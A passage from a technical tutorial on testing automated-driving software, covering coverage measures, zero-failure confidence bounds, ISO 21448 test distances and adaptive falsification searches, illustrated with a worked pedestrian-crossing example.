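Barbot and colleagues propose a more direct use, setting f to 1 for inputs that lead to incorrect behaviour and 0 for all others. The average of f is then the failure volume. Region A is bounded in three coordinates, so describing it takes eight boxes with a corner at the origin, and the share of tests inside it can differ from its volume by up to eight times the star discrepancy. Guaranteeing at least one test in a region with a volume of 0.001 therefore requires a star discrepancy below 0.000125. Suzuki's bound gives 1.8 billion tests for that discrepancy, whereas a grid with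 a dispersion of 0.05 guarantees a test in the region with 100,000. If the failure region has a slanted or curved boundary, V(f) is infinite and the inequality provides no limit.

The low-discrepancy set could still hit a failure region more often than random tests, but only up to a limit. Shifting any pattern of 500 tests by a random amount in each coordinate, wrapping round from 1 to 0, keeps its evenness but makes each test equally likely to land anywhere. On average 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 tests land in region A, so the probability of hitting it can't exceed 50%. Independent random tests hit it 39% of the time. For region B the limit is 0.5%, and random tests nearly reach it. Even spacing helps when a failure region is about as large as the gaps between tests, but makes almost no difference when the region is much smaller.

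Giving up randomness also has a drawback. OpenTURNS's *Low Discrepancy Sequence*, part of a statistics library's documentation, warns that the confidence intervals used for random samples do not apply to these sequences, and that only the Koksma–Hlawka inequality bounds their error.

### Star discrepancy in testing tools

Testers of hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches such as gear changes, adopted star discrepancy as a coverage measure. In *Efficient Guiding Strategies for Testing of Temporal Properties of Hybrid Systems*, Dreossi, Dang and colleagues define coverage as 1 minus the star discrepancy, which they estimate from upper and lower bounds because they know of no efficient way to calculate it exactly. They build on gRRT, an earlier algorithm by Dang and Nahhal that grows a tree of the states a system has reached. At each step, gRRT picks a target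 state, preferring poorly covered areas, finds a nearby state already in the tree, and simulates a short stretch from there under some input. Dreossi and colleagues also use robustness values to choose where the tree grows, and they use coverage to move the search out of areas where those values are low but never negative.

These tools measure coverage over the system's states. A tester can set a parameter to any value, but a car can't reach every combination of speed and position, so a search may waste effort on unreachable states. Dang's slides describe later work with Arvind Adimoolam and others that searches the space of input signals instead. The method divides this space into rectangles, runs new tests in those with low coverage or low robustness values, and then starts local searches from the lowest values found. On a model of an engine controller, it found a violation from all four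 random starting points listed, while the local search alone found none within 5,000 seconds. On an industrial fuel-control example, it succeeded from three of four starting points with one way of dividing the space and from one of four with another. Plain uniform sampling also succeeded from three of four.

Dreossi also contributed to early work on images. *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2017) used low-discrepancy sequences to choose modifications of road pictures, and reports that these sequences revealed clusters of errors as well as isolated cases that uniform sampling would have had difficulty finding. Any well-spread set of points could plausibly reveal the clusters, but the claim about isolated cases fits poorly with the ceiling calculated above, unless those cases were larger than they looked. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical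 Systems with Machine Learning Components* used 1,000 points from a low-discrepancy lattice to map where AlexNet and Inception-v3, two image classifiers of the 2010s, failed to detect a car.

*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018) added such failures to the training data, and offered low-discrepancy sampling alongside uniform sampling and an adaptive method. Tools such as VerifAI have since included Halton sampling as one of several options. In *On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification*, Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues (2024) measured coverage with cells instead of star discrepancy because star discrepancy is hard to calculate and interpret. They also doubt that testers can use coverage to decide when to stop, since failures tend to cluster and a well-covered space can still contain them.

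### Ruling out failures between the tests

Coverage can exclude failures everywhere only with an assumption about what happens between tests. Suppose the robustness value changes by at most L for each unit of distance, a property known as Lipschitz continuity. Every point of the cube has a test within a distance equal to the dispersion, so its robustness value can't be lower than that test's value by more than L times the dispersion. Therefore

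lowest value anywhere ≥ lowest value observed − L × dispersion

If the right-hand side is above zero, no concrete scenario in the cube fails.

If the lowest value in the pedestrian tests is 0.3 m, the dispersion must be below 0.3/L. A grid with k values per parameter has a dispersion of 1/(2k).

| L (metres per unit) | Dispersion must be below | Values per parameter | Tests | Time at one minute per run |
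|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 4 | 4⁵ = 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 10 | 0.03 | 17 | 17⁵ = 1,419,857 | 2.7 years |

A fivefold increase in L multiplies the number of tests by almost 1,400. An L of 2 is also optimistic. If the range of starting times spans one second, a pedestrian walking at 1.8 m/s can be 1.8 m further back at one end of the range than at the other. The starting time alone could therefore account for an L of 1.8, before the other four parameters are included.

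The recorded 0.3 m may also be too high because of the simulator's sampling interval. At 100 samples a second, the error could be 0.06 m, which would leave a margin of 0.24 m and, with L = 2, require 5⁵ = 3,125 tests. At 20 samples a second, the error could be 0.28 m, which would leave a margin of only 0.02 m.

A more serious difficulty is that the car may have no finite L. A detector reports a pedestrian when its confidence passes a threshold, and at the edge of region A a tiny increase in fog can make it miss her. If the robustness value drops from 2 m to −0.5 m between fog densities of 0.400 and 0.401, L must be at least 2,500. If it drops by the same amount over a tenth of that interval, L must be at least 25,000. If the function jumps, the drop remains however short the interval, so no L is large enough and no finite number of tests satisfies the inequality.

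Smaller jumps occur even when the car always detects the pedestrian. With a camera that takes 20 images a second, a little more fog may delay detection by one image, so the car brakes 0.05 s later and stops 0.56 m further on. Requiring the lowest observed value to exceed L × dispersion + J allows for jumps up to a known size J, but a lowest value of 0.3 m can't meet that requirement when J is 0.56 m.

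Estimating L from the tests themselves is unsafe, because tests that miss a failure also miss the steep slope around it. Suppose the 1,024 grid tests give robustness values between 0.3 and 0.7 m. Neighbouring tests are 0.25 apart, so the steepest slope between any two is at most 0.4/0.25 = 1.6. With L = 1.6, the lower bound on robustness across the whole cube would be 0.3 − 1.6 × 0.125 = 0.1 m, so the whole cube would appear safe. But the grid's coordinates are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, so the tests would miss the failures in region B if it spans 0.2 to 0.3 in every parameter. A trustworthy L has to come from another source, such as the physics of the car or a mathematical analysis of its software, though analysing the software means no longer treating it as a black box.

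*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) bases a coverage measure on a related assumption. It puts a box around each passed test, extending a "tolerable resolution" w on either side in each parameter, and counts the whole box as verified. The verified scenario volume is the part of the space that these boxes fill. The number of passed tests needed for full coverage is at least the total volume divided by the volume of one box. In the pedestrian cube, 500 passed tests whose boxes don't overlap verify 0.5% of the volume when w = 0.05 and 49% when w = 0.125.

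Zhao and colleagues leave the choice of w to the verification requirement and "optimistically assume" that the field will agree on how much space one test represents. The Lipschitz argument gives a value for w where its premise holds, because a test with robustness value ρ rules out failure at every distance below ρ/L. The box size then varies from test to test. With L = 10, a test with a 3 m margin rules out failure within 0.3 of it in every parameter, while a test with a 0.3 m margin does so only within 0.03. A tester could therefore save runs by spacing tests widely where the margin is large and closely where it is small.

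## What a run of random tests without failure proves

The grid argument rules out failures between tests only if the tester knows how fast the robustness value can change. Random testing doesn't require that knowledge, but it supports a weaker claim. A run without failure gives an upper bound on how much of the space can fail, but the bound never reaches zero and doesn't show where the failures might be.

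Suppose a share p of the parameter space fails. A concrete scenario drawn uniformly at random then passes with probability 1 − p. If the tester draws N scenarios independently, the probabilities multiply, so all of them pass with probability

(1 − p)^N

She wants to claim that the failure volume is below some limit ε. If the claim is false, p is at least ε, and N tests all pass with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. She picks N so that this probability is no larger than β, the risk she will accept of believing a false claim. Taking logarithms gives

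N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

That many passes support "failure volume below ε" at confidence 1 − β.

| Claim | Passes needed at 95% | Passes needed at 99% | Time for 95% at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure volume below 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 5 hours |
| Below 0.001 (region A) | 2,995 | 4,603 | 2 days |
| Below 0.00001 (region B) | 299,572 | 460,515 | 208 days |

After 500 passes, the tester can claim only that the failure volume is below 0.6%, which is six times the volume of region A. If she reaches 2,995 passes, she can claim that it is below 0.1%. But a car that fails only in region B would pass all 2,995 tests 97% of the time, and her claim would be true of that car despite the defect.

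### Why the number of parameters drops out

The formula uses the total volume of the failures, so it makes no difference whether they form one box, a thin curved sheet or a thousand specks. It doesn't contain the number of parameters either. If the tester adds five parameters that have no effect on region A, its volume stays at 0.001 and 2,995 tests are still enough, whereas a grid with ten values per parameter would grow by a factor of 100,000.

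A small bound on the volume of the failure region is less reassuring when there are more parameters, because a region of the same volume can span more of each parameter's range. If every range is scaled to length 1, a cube with a volume of 0.001 is 0.25 wide in five dimensions and 0.5 wide in ten. With ten parameters, 2,995 passes therefore do not rule out a failure region that spans half of every range.

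If a failure occurs only inside a window 0.1 wide in every parameter, the volume of that window shrinks tenfold with each added parameter. Random testing needs 299 tests for a 95% chance of hitting the window with two parameters, 299,572 with five, and about 30 billion with ten. Each of these is about three times the number of tests in a grid with a dispersion of 0.05, which is certain to hit the window.

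### The rule of three and the driving distance in ISO 21448

For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. The formula then reduces to the rule of three: after N passes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure volume is about 3/N. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/N.

Engineers used this reasoning on nuclear reactors long before they applied it to cars. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a reactor protection system that had to handle 5,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, to show that it would fail in fewer than one emergency in a thousand. The paper calls one in a thousand a modest target and explains that the reactor had other lines of defence, including a simple secondary system without software.

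Road tests count kilometres instead of scenarios. Suppose failures occur independently at an average rate of R per kilometre. Cut a distance τ into n short pieces, each with a failure probability of Rτ/n. The probability of no failure is (1 − Rτ/n)^n, which approaches e^(−Rτ) as the pieces get shorter. Setting this equal to α at the highest acceptable rate, A, gives

τ = −ln(α) / A

This formula appears in ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when a driving function works as built but handles a situation badly. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, trace it to Littlewood and Wright. The standard's example is emergency braking that activates without reason. It derives A from the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If that rate were one per million kilometres, a claim at 95% confidence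 would require 3 million kilometres without unintended braking.

The standard requires no particular confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues put the level in the standard's example at 67% and say that raising it to 99% would multiply the distance by 4.6. That factor is correct for a starting level of 63%, where −ln α is 1 and the car has to drive the million kilometres only once. From 67%, the factor would be about 4.2.

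### The Bayesian version and the rule of succession

A Bayesian tester treats the failure volume itself as uncertain. She starts with a prior distribution, which says how likely she finds each value of p before testing, and the results turn it into a posterior distribution. With a uniform prior, all values from 0 to 1 start out equally likely. N passes multiply the weight of each value by (1 − p)^N, and the posterior probability that p is below ε comes to

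1 − (1 − ε)^(N+1)

The exponent is one higher than before, so she needs one test fewer: 2,994 for region A.

The probability that the next test fails is the posterior mean of p, which is 1/(N + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, and with k failures among the N tests it becomes (k + 1)/(N + 2). After 500 passes, the next test fails with probability 1/502, or about 0.2%. The next n tests all pass with probability (N + 1)/(N + n + 1), so the chance of another 501 passes is one half.

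Littlewood and Wright prefer to state a safety requirement as a prediction of how likely the system is to survive future emergencies, because people want to know whether it will work during its life. In their example, 4,602 tests without failure give 99% confidence that the probability of failure per emergency is below 0.001, but only an 82% chance that the system will survive the next 1,000 emergencies.

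All of this depends on the prior. A uniform prior is odd for a nearly finished car, since it assigns a 50% probability to the car failing in more than half of all scenarios. Betschinske and colleagues discuss a common alternative, Jeffreys' prior, which puts more weight near zero. It would cut the distance required at 95% confidence from 3.0/A to 1.9/A with no extra test driving, and they conclude that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify a shorter test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures, the conclusions are highly sensitive to the prior.

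Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this dependence. The tester states only a partial belief, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that agrees with it. Suppose she is 90% sure beforehand that the failure volume is at most 0.0001. A formula in Salako and Muhammad (2026), *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, gives a least favourable prior with 90% of the probability at exactly 0.0001 and the other 10% just above 0.001. Her odds start at 9 to 1, and each pass multiplies them by 0.9999/0.999. They reach 19 to 1, which is 95%, after 830 tests. If she is only 50% sure beforehand, she needs 3,270 tests, more than the classical test requires. The reduction in tests therefore comes entirely from her 90% prior belief, which she needs other evidence to justify.

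### What 95% confidence means

In the classical version, the 95% is a property of the test rather than the car. At most 5% of cars with a failure volume of 0.001 or more would pass 2,995 random tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes such a figure as the extent to which the test challenges an unreliable system.

The probability that a car which passes is good enough depends on the mix of designs tested as well as on the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%. Suppose 100 designs are tested, of which 90 have a failure volume of 0.001 and ten have no failures at all. On average 4.5 of the 90 pass, along with all ten of the others, so 31% of the designs that pass should have been stopped. The Bayesian version does give a probability for the individual car, but it requires a prior.

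A car with a failure volume of 0.002 passes only 0.25% of the time, so very bad cars are unlikely to pass. But the 95% confidence statement doesn't mean that 95% of scenarios are safe or that the failure volume is zero.

### Volume and frequency on the road

A run of uniformly drawn tests without failure puts an upper limit on the volume of the failure region, but the car may fail more often than that in traffic. Region A fills 0.1% of the cube, yet if one real crossing in fifty has its light, fog and clothing, the car fails at 2% of crossings. The tester can convert a volume limit into a frequency limit if she knows how much more common any part of the cube can be on the road than in her tests. If it is at most twenty times as common, a volume limit of 0.001 becomes a frequency limit of 0.02.

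Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure when tests are divided into classes. In their example, 3,000 passes give a limit of 0.001 at 95% confidence. One of the five classes received only six of those tests because engineers expected it to make up 0.2% of cases. If it actually makes up 10.2%, the limit rises to 0.04. Another 300 passes in that class lower the limit to 0.0022. Adding 300 passes to every class restores the limit to 0.001, provided no class is more than ten percentage points more common than expected, but this requires 50% more tests.

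The tester could instead draw her scenarios from the road distribution, so that the same formulas bound the failure frequency directly. She would need good data on how sun, fog, clothing and walking speed occur together, and conditions that are rare in traffic would be just as rare in her tests. Importance sampling estimates crash rates from deliberately skewed tests by correcting for the skew afterwards.

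### Independence and the oracle

The tester may multiply the N probabilities only if the tests are independent. Suppose she draws 300 scenarios at random and makes ten slight variations of each. If the ten always pass or fail together, her 3,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 300, and the limit is 0.01 instead of 0.001. An adaptive search also breaks independence, because earlier results determine where it tests next, so she can't simply put its number of passes into the formula.

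Tests can also influence each other through the software if something in its memory survives from one run to the next. Reactor protection systems largely avoid this because operators reset them after each shutdown. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, recommends restoring exactly the same state, including that of the operating system, before every test. Random variation in results between runs, as in the repeated simulations by Fremont and colleagues, is less of a problem. The limit then applies to the probability that a random test fails, so a scenario that fails half the time counts for half its volume.

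What happens at one moment on the road affects what happens next, and Salako and Muhammad say that successive decisions by a car's software are at best approximately independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for dependence by adding a second unknown to the model, the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed.

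Böhme points out that a statistical guarantee covers only the kinds of failure that the test oracle can recognise. If the oracle misses a fifth of the failure volume, a limit of 0.001 becomes 0.00125.

### Looking early and carrying on

As long as every test passes, the tester can check the results and stop at any point. After n passes, her 95% upper limit on the failure volume is about 3/n. For a car with a failure volume of 0.001, that limit first falls below the true value at test 2,995, and the car gets that far without a failure only 5% of the time. Checking earlier doesn't increase the risk of a wrong limit, because the limit is still above 0.001 at every earlier test.

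One failure in 4,742 tests also supports a limit of 0.001 at 95% confidence, if the tester planned on 4,742 tests from the start. Suppose instead that she planned on 2,995, saw one failure and extended the run to 4,742. A car with a failure volume of 0.001 gets through the first 2,995 tests without a failure 5% of the time, and another 2.6% of the time it fails once in those tests and never in the extension. Her risk of wrongly passing the car is therefore 7.6%, and a second extension on the same pattern raises it to 9.4%. For this reason, the fixed test that Betschinske and colleagues derive from the standard doesn't allow extensions.

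A sequential test allows them. The best known is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares how well two values explain the results. Take an unacceptable failure volume of 0.001 and an acceptable one of 0.0001. The tester starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.9999/0.999 after each pass and by 0.0001/0.001 = 0.1 after each failure, and accepts the car if the score reaches 20. (Wald's version also has a lower boundary for rejection.) If the true failure volume is 0.001, the average multiplier is

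0.999 × (0.9999/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.1 = 1

The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt reaches 20 with a probability of at most 1/20, however long he plays. If the failure volume is larger, the game is unfavorable to him and the same limit holds. The risk of accepting an unacceptable car therefore stays at or below 5%, no matter how often the tester checks the score or how long she keeps testing.

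This requires 3,327 tests instead of 2,995 if nothing fails, and about 2,558 more for each failure. The guarantee also depends on choosing the two values correctly. Betschinske and colleagues found that a published proposal for driver-assistance systems compared a barely acceptable system with a worse one, which gives some unacceptable systems too high a chance of passing.

Confidence sequences extend the idea from two failure volumes to every possible one. The tester runs a test of this kind for each volume at once, and after each result she reports the volumes she hasn't yet ruled out. With 95% probability, she never rules out the true volume.

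### Repair and retest

In practice, engineers who find a counterexample repair the software and test again. Suppose each repair removes that failure but leaves the failure volume at about 0.001, because the software has other faults or the repair creates new ones. Each new run of 2,995 tests then has a 5% chance of finding no failure. Over ten runs, the chance that at least one finds no failure is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Engineers who report only the last run would still claim 95% confidence.

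The reactor project faced this problem. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same series of tests. Littlewood and Wright object that this proposal, which seemed strict because it gave no credit for earlier passes, also ignores the evidence from the failure. Their rule counts every test and every failure since the beginning. To show with 99% confidence that the probability of failure per test is below 0.001, it requires 4,602 tests in total with no failures, 6,635 with one and 8,402 with two. The repaired system must therefore pass another 5,635 tests if the first failure comes at test 1,000, or another 2,033 if it comes at test 4,602. They prefer a stricter version based on predictions, under which every failure lengthens the next series of tests.

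Neither version assumes that the repair reduced the failure volume, since one fault may account for almost none of it. As Littlewood and Wright acknowledge, they also don't cover a repair that makes the software much worse. A tester can guard against that by dividing her 5% risk among the attempts in advance, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and so on, halving each time. The first attempt then takes 3,688 passes, and each later one takes about 693 more than the one before. The total risk of accepting any version of the software with a failure volume of 0.001 or more stays below 5%, whatever the repairs did.

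Each attempt needs freshly drawn scenarios, because engineers may have tuned the repair to the old ones. The software must also stay unchanged throughout the attempt. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as evidence of reliability only for the version tested, and expects some road testing of every new version. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between significant updates, though they cite methods for reusing earlier evidence after a change if the assessor can justify assumptions about what the change improved.

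### Ways to shorten the test

Driving millions of kilometres without a failure is expensive, and Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways to reduce the distance. For each, they considered whether the reduction can be quantified, what threatens its validity, what engineers still need before they can use the method, and whether it works on a black box. They describe the ratings as subjective.

One of the better-rated methods refines the accepted failure rate. If only one in twenty unintended brakings causes a collision, the accepted rate of unintended braking can be twenty times as high as if every one did, and the required test distance falls to a twentieth. Another method estimates separately how often a trigger occurs and how often it leads to the failure. False collision warnings inside the software may be far more common than unintended braking, so engineers can estimate their rate sooner.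 The risks of error in the two estimates add up, and the method fails if old data on how often warnings lead to braking no longer fit the new system.

Lowering the confidence level also shortens the test, but Betschinske and colleagues say that doing so without a good reason may be negligent. Splitting the system into redundant channels helps only if the channels don't share failures.

Extreme value analysis fits a statistical distribution to near misses, the closest encounters, and extrapolates to collisions. In published studies it needed much less driving than the zero-failure test, but the results depend heavily on how the analyst measures closeness. The method also assumes that near misses lead up to failures. The robustness value drops suddenly at the edge of region A, so encounters outside the region would not indicate that it exists.

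All ten methods had substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace road testing. Scenario-based testing, which includes the pedestrian search, cannot be converted directly into kilometres. To replace kilometres with scenarios, engineers would have to show that the scenarios cover at least as much as the driving would have, but Betschinske and colleagues found no specific threshold in the literature for how much coverage is enough.

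## How cross-entropy, genetic and Bayesian searches choose tests

Random testing needs 208 days for a 95% chance of hitting region B, and most of that time would go to scenarios in which the car stops with metres to spare. An adaptive search uses the robustness values of earlier tests to choose later ones, so it can run more of its tests where the margin is small. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) report in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical System* that a search guided by robustness falsified properties more consistently than uniform sampling. With an adaptive search, however, the zero-failure bound no longer applies, and large parts of the cube may get hardly any tests.

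### A slope and a cliff

How much an adaptive search gains depends on how the robustness value changes around a failure. Suppose region B spans 0.2 to 0.3 in every parameter, so its centre is at 0.25. Detection gets gradually later as the light, fog and clothing approach that point, and the pedestrian's speed and starting time bring her gradually closer to the car. Let δ be the largest difference from 0.25 in any parameter. Around region B,

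robustness value = 10 × (δ − 0.05) metres

until it levels off at 2 m, where δ = 0.25. The value is −0.5 at the centre, zero at the edge of the region and positive on the slope outside it.

Region A spans 0.7 to 0.8 in sun elevation, fog density and clothing brightness. As before, the value is 2 m right up to the edge and −0.5 m inside, with no slope between them.

The slope around region B fills a cube 0.5 wide, which is 1/32 (3.1%) of the space. That is 3,125 times the volume of region B itself and 31 times the volume of region A. A hundred random tests have a 96% chance of landing at least once on the slope, and from there lower values lead towards the failure. Only a test inside region A reveals that it exists. An adaptive search therefore finds region B more easily than region A, even though a random test is a hundred times more likely to hit region A.

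### Cross-entropy search

A cross-entropy search draws tests from a probability distribution and keeps adjusting that distribution towards the tests with the lowest robustness values. The pedestrian tester could draw 500 scenarios uniformly, simulate them and keep the ten with the lowest robustness values. For each parameter, she would calculate the mean and standard deviation across those ten. She would then draw the next 500 scenarios from normal distributions with these means and standard deviations, redrawing any that fall outside the cube, and again keep the ten lowest.

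Cross-entropy search gets its name from the refitting step. Cross-entropy measures how poorly a distribution matches a set of data, and the step picks the distribution that best matches the kept tests. Among normal distributions, that is the one with the same mean and standard deviation as the kept tests.

About 16 of the first 500 tests land on the slope around region B, so the ten lowest typically all come from there. These ten lie roughly within a cube 0.46 wide, which gives a standard deviation of 0.13 in each parameter, compared with 0.29 for the uniform distribution. Each later round cuts the standard deviation to about a third of its previous value. The table ignores sampling error in the fitted means and standard deviations, and assumes that no test in the first round hits region A.

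| Round | Spread in each parameter | Average failures in region B | Chance that a given test hits region A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1 | 3 in 100 billion |
| 3 | 0.045 | about 100 | effectively zero |
| 4 | 0.016 | nearly all 500 | effectively zero |

After 1,500 tests, the tester has about a hundred counterexamples in region B, where uniform sampling would take 100,000 tests on average to find one. But after a single refit, region A, the larger defect, is more than three standard deviations from the mean in three parameters, so the search can no longer reach it in practice.

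In 39% of searches, a test in the first round hits region A. The tester then has a counterexample, but the search doesn't follow it up, because each parameter has only one mean and the other nine kept tests come from the slope around region B. The new mean is about 0.3, so the next 500 tests have only about a 1 in 600 chance of hitting region A again.

If the search keeps more tests, it narrows more slowly, but more of those tests give no guidance about where to search next. Keeping 50 tests from the first round, for example, would include about 34 from the region where every test scores 2 m, and the choice among those would be arbitrary.

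Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos (2012) introduced the technique to this field in *Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems using the cross-entropy method*. They argued that choosing inputs uniformly is often inefficient and that a better distribution is hard to pick beforehand, so the search should adapt the distribution as it goes. They considered several families of distributions. The family matters because a mixture of two normal distributions could keep sampling near both defects if the selected tests included enough from each. *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems* lists cross-entropy among the optimisers in S-TaLiRo, a falsification tool, alongside simulated annealing and ant-colony optimisation.

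A close relative, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), also fits the correlations between parameters. *BEACON* (Yancosek and Baheri, 2024) describes the same cycle of drawing candidates, ranking them by robustness and refitting to the best. Fitting correlations helps when failures lie along a diagonal in the parameter space. For example, a fast pedestrian who starts late can reach the same spot at the same moment as a slow one who starts early. A distribution that treats speed and starting time separately would waste many draws on combinations where the pedestrian and the car don't meet.

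A cross-entropy search often stops when the spread has collapsed, for instance to below 0.01 in every parameter. In the example, this happens after the fourth round, or 2,000 tests. A collapsed spread means that another round would mostly repeat scenarios the tester has already run, but it gives no information about the rest of the cube.

The spread can collapse even when every test scores the same. The ten kept tests are then a random selection. The program divides by ten when it calculates their variance, so the result is on average 10% lower than the variance of the distribution they came from. This loss compounds from round to round, and after 64 rounds the average variance has dropped to that of a spread of 0.01. A tester couldn't tell from the final spread alone whether the search had closed in on a defect.

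### Genetic search

A genetic search works with a population of tests and combines the better ones to make new ones. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, use it on an emergency-braking scenario close to the pedestrian example, with the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which she sets off as parameters. Their search starts with a Latin hypercube of 20 scenarios and then repeats four steps:

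1. Selection picks parents, usually by tournament. The program draws a few scenarios from the population and takes the fittest, which for a falsification search can mean the one with the lowest robustness value.
2. Crossover combines the parameters of two parents into new scenarios.
3. Mutation changes some parameters at random.
4. Survival decides, after the simulator has run the new scenarios, which of the old and new ones form the next population.

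In the pedestrian example, two parents on the slope might produce a failing child like this. The crossover shown takes each value from one parent or the other.

| | Sun | Fog | Clothing | Speed | Start | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 1.5 m |
| Parent 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 1.5 m |
| After crossover | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.5 m |
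| After mutation | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.28 | −0.1 m |

Each parent is far from region B in at least one parameter, but the child inherits good values from both. Crossover can also produce children worse than either parent, but survivor selection removes them.

None of this works around region A. A scenario with the right sun and fog but the wrong clothing scores 2 m, the same as one with all three wrong. Selection therefore doesn't favor the partial match, and the search soon loses it.

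The population also contracts, like the cross-entropy distribution. *SimFusion* uses simulated binary crossover, which places children near their parents, at distances proportional to the difference between the two parents. Once the population has gathered in one region, only mutation can produce a distant scenario. Suppose mutation replaces each of the five parameters with probability 0.2, drawing the new value from anywhere in the parameter's range. To get from region B to region A, it must change sun, fog and clothing together, and each must land in a window 0.1 wide. The probability is (0.2 × 0.1)³ = 0.000008, which is 125 times lower than for a random test. Mutation can't reach region A in stages either, because the intermediate scenarios score 2 m and don't survive.

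Many genetic searches stop when the lowest robustness value hasn't fallen for k generations. This can happen because the population has settled at the centre of region B, where the value is −0.5 m and can't fall further on this scale, or because the search is stuck on flat ground. Suppose ten generations of 20 tests find nothing below 2 m. If those 200 tests were spread as well as random ones, they would have had only a 0.2% chance of missing the slope around region B, so the lack of progress would be good evidence that there is no slope of that size. But they would have had an 82% chance of missing region A. If the tests had clustered, the evidence would be even weaker.

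### NSGA-II and the failures it leaves behind

To take the severity of an impact into account, a tester could add the car's speed at its closest approach as a second measure, but then she has to decide how many centimetres of gap are worth one metre per second. Multi-objective search avoids this exchange rate by comparing tests through dominance. One test dominates another if it is at least as bad for safety on both measures and worse on at least one. (Optimisation papers call this "better", because the search is looking for danger.)

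Suppose one test has a smallest gap of 0.3 m at 2 m/s, a second has 0.9 m at 8 m/s, and a third has 1.2 m at 6 m/s. The second dominates the third because it comes closer at a higher speed. Neither of the first two dominates the other. The tests that no other test dominates form the Pareto front.

NSGA-II is the most common genetic search built on this idea. It pools parents and children and sorts them into layers. The first layer is the Pareto front of the pool, the second is the front of what remains, and so on. It fills the next population one layer at a time. If a layer doesn't fit completely, it keeps the tests whose neighbours in that layer are farthest away, as measured by crowding distance. This distance is between results, not between scenarios, so two near-identical scenarios count as well spread if they produce different gaps and speeds, while a failure in fog and a failure in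 low sun count as crowded if their gaps and speeds are similar.

*Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) argues that Pareto-based searches are unsuited to covering a failure region. With two measures, the Pareto front is at most a curve, while the failing results fill an area. In general, the front has at least one dimension fewer than the space of results, and the scenarios that produce it have at least one dimension fewer than the scenario space. A run with a gap of 0.2 m at 5 m/s dominates one with 0.3 m at 4 m/s, so a search for the front discards the second run, even though it is also a failure and may have another cause.

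The argument about dimensions explains the direction of the search but not how well it covers a region. Any finite set of tests, even a random one, has dimension zero, and a search also finds failures on its way to the front. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence of coverage, particularly because they count failures found at every stage.

The main experiment tested an industrial parking system in simulation, with a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle. It varied three parameters: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and her starting time. To locate the failures, the team ran a 25 × 25 × 25 grid of 15,625 scenarios, which took at least 43 hours. They then ran each search ten times, with 2,000 simulations per run, and calculated the average distance from each failing grid point to the nearest failure the search had found. This measure resembles dispersion, but it averages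 the distances instead of taking the maximum, and it covers only the failing part of the space.

The table shows results for the widest of three definitions of failure, under which 3.6% of the grid failed. OMOPSO is a particle swarm method, in which tests move through the space towards good positions found earlier.

| Search | Failures found in one run | Average distance to a found failure | Iteration of first failure (average) |
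|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 429 | 0.231 | 1.5 |
| NSGA-II with diversity terms | 137 | 0.153 | 1.1 |
| OMOPSO | 57 | 0.106 | 1.8 |
| Random | 89 | 0.073 | 5 |

Random search was the slowest to find a failure but covered the existing failures best. NSGA-II found almost five times as many failures, but they lay close together. Under the strictest definition of failure, which 0.4% of the grid met, NSGA-II found 111 failures in one run and random search found ten. Random search still had the lower average distance, 0.272 against 0.438, but the difference was not statistically significant with ten runs each. In a second experiment, on a classifier of handwritten digits, random search covered the failures better under all three definitions.

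These failure regions were large enough for 2,000 random tests to hit several times, so the comparison doesn't apply to a region like B, which 2,000 random tests miss 98% of the time.

Sorokin and colleagues chose the budget of 2,000 because preliminary runs showed that more generations hardly improved the coverage of failures. But NSGA-II levelled off at an average distance three times that of random search, so it had stopped improving without covering the failures. The team could see this only because they had already run the grid. Without a grid, a tester keeps finding new failures but can't tell how much of the failure region they leave out.

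### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation chooses the next test using a surrogate model, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator fitted to the tests run so far. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process. For any untested scenario, it gives a mean, which estimates the robustness value, and a standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty of that estimate.

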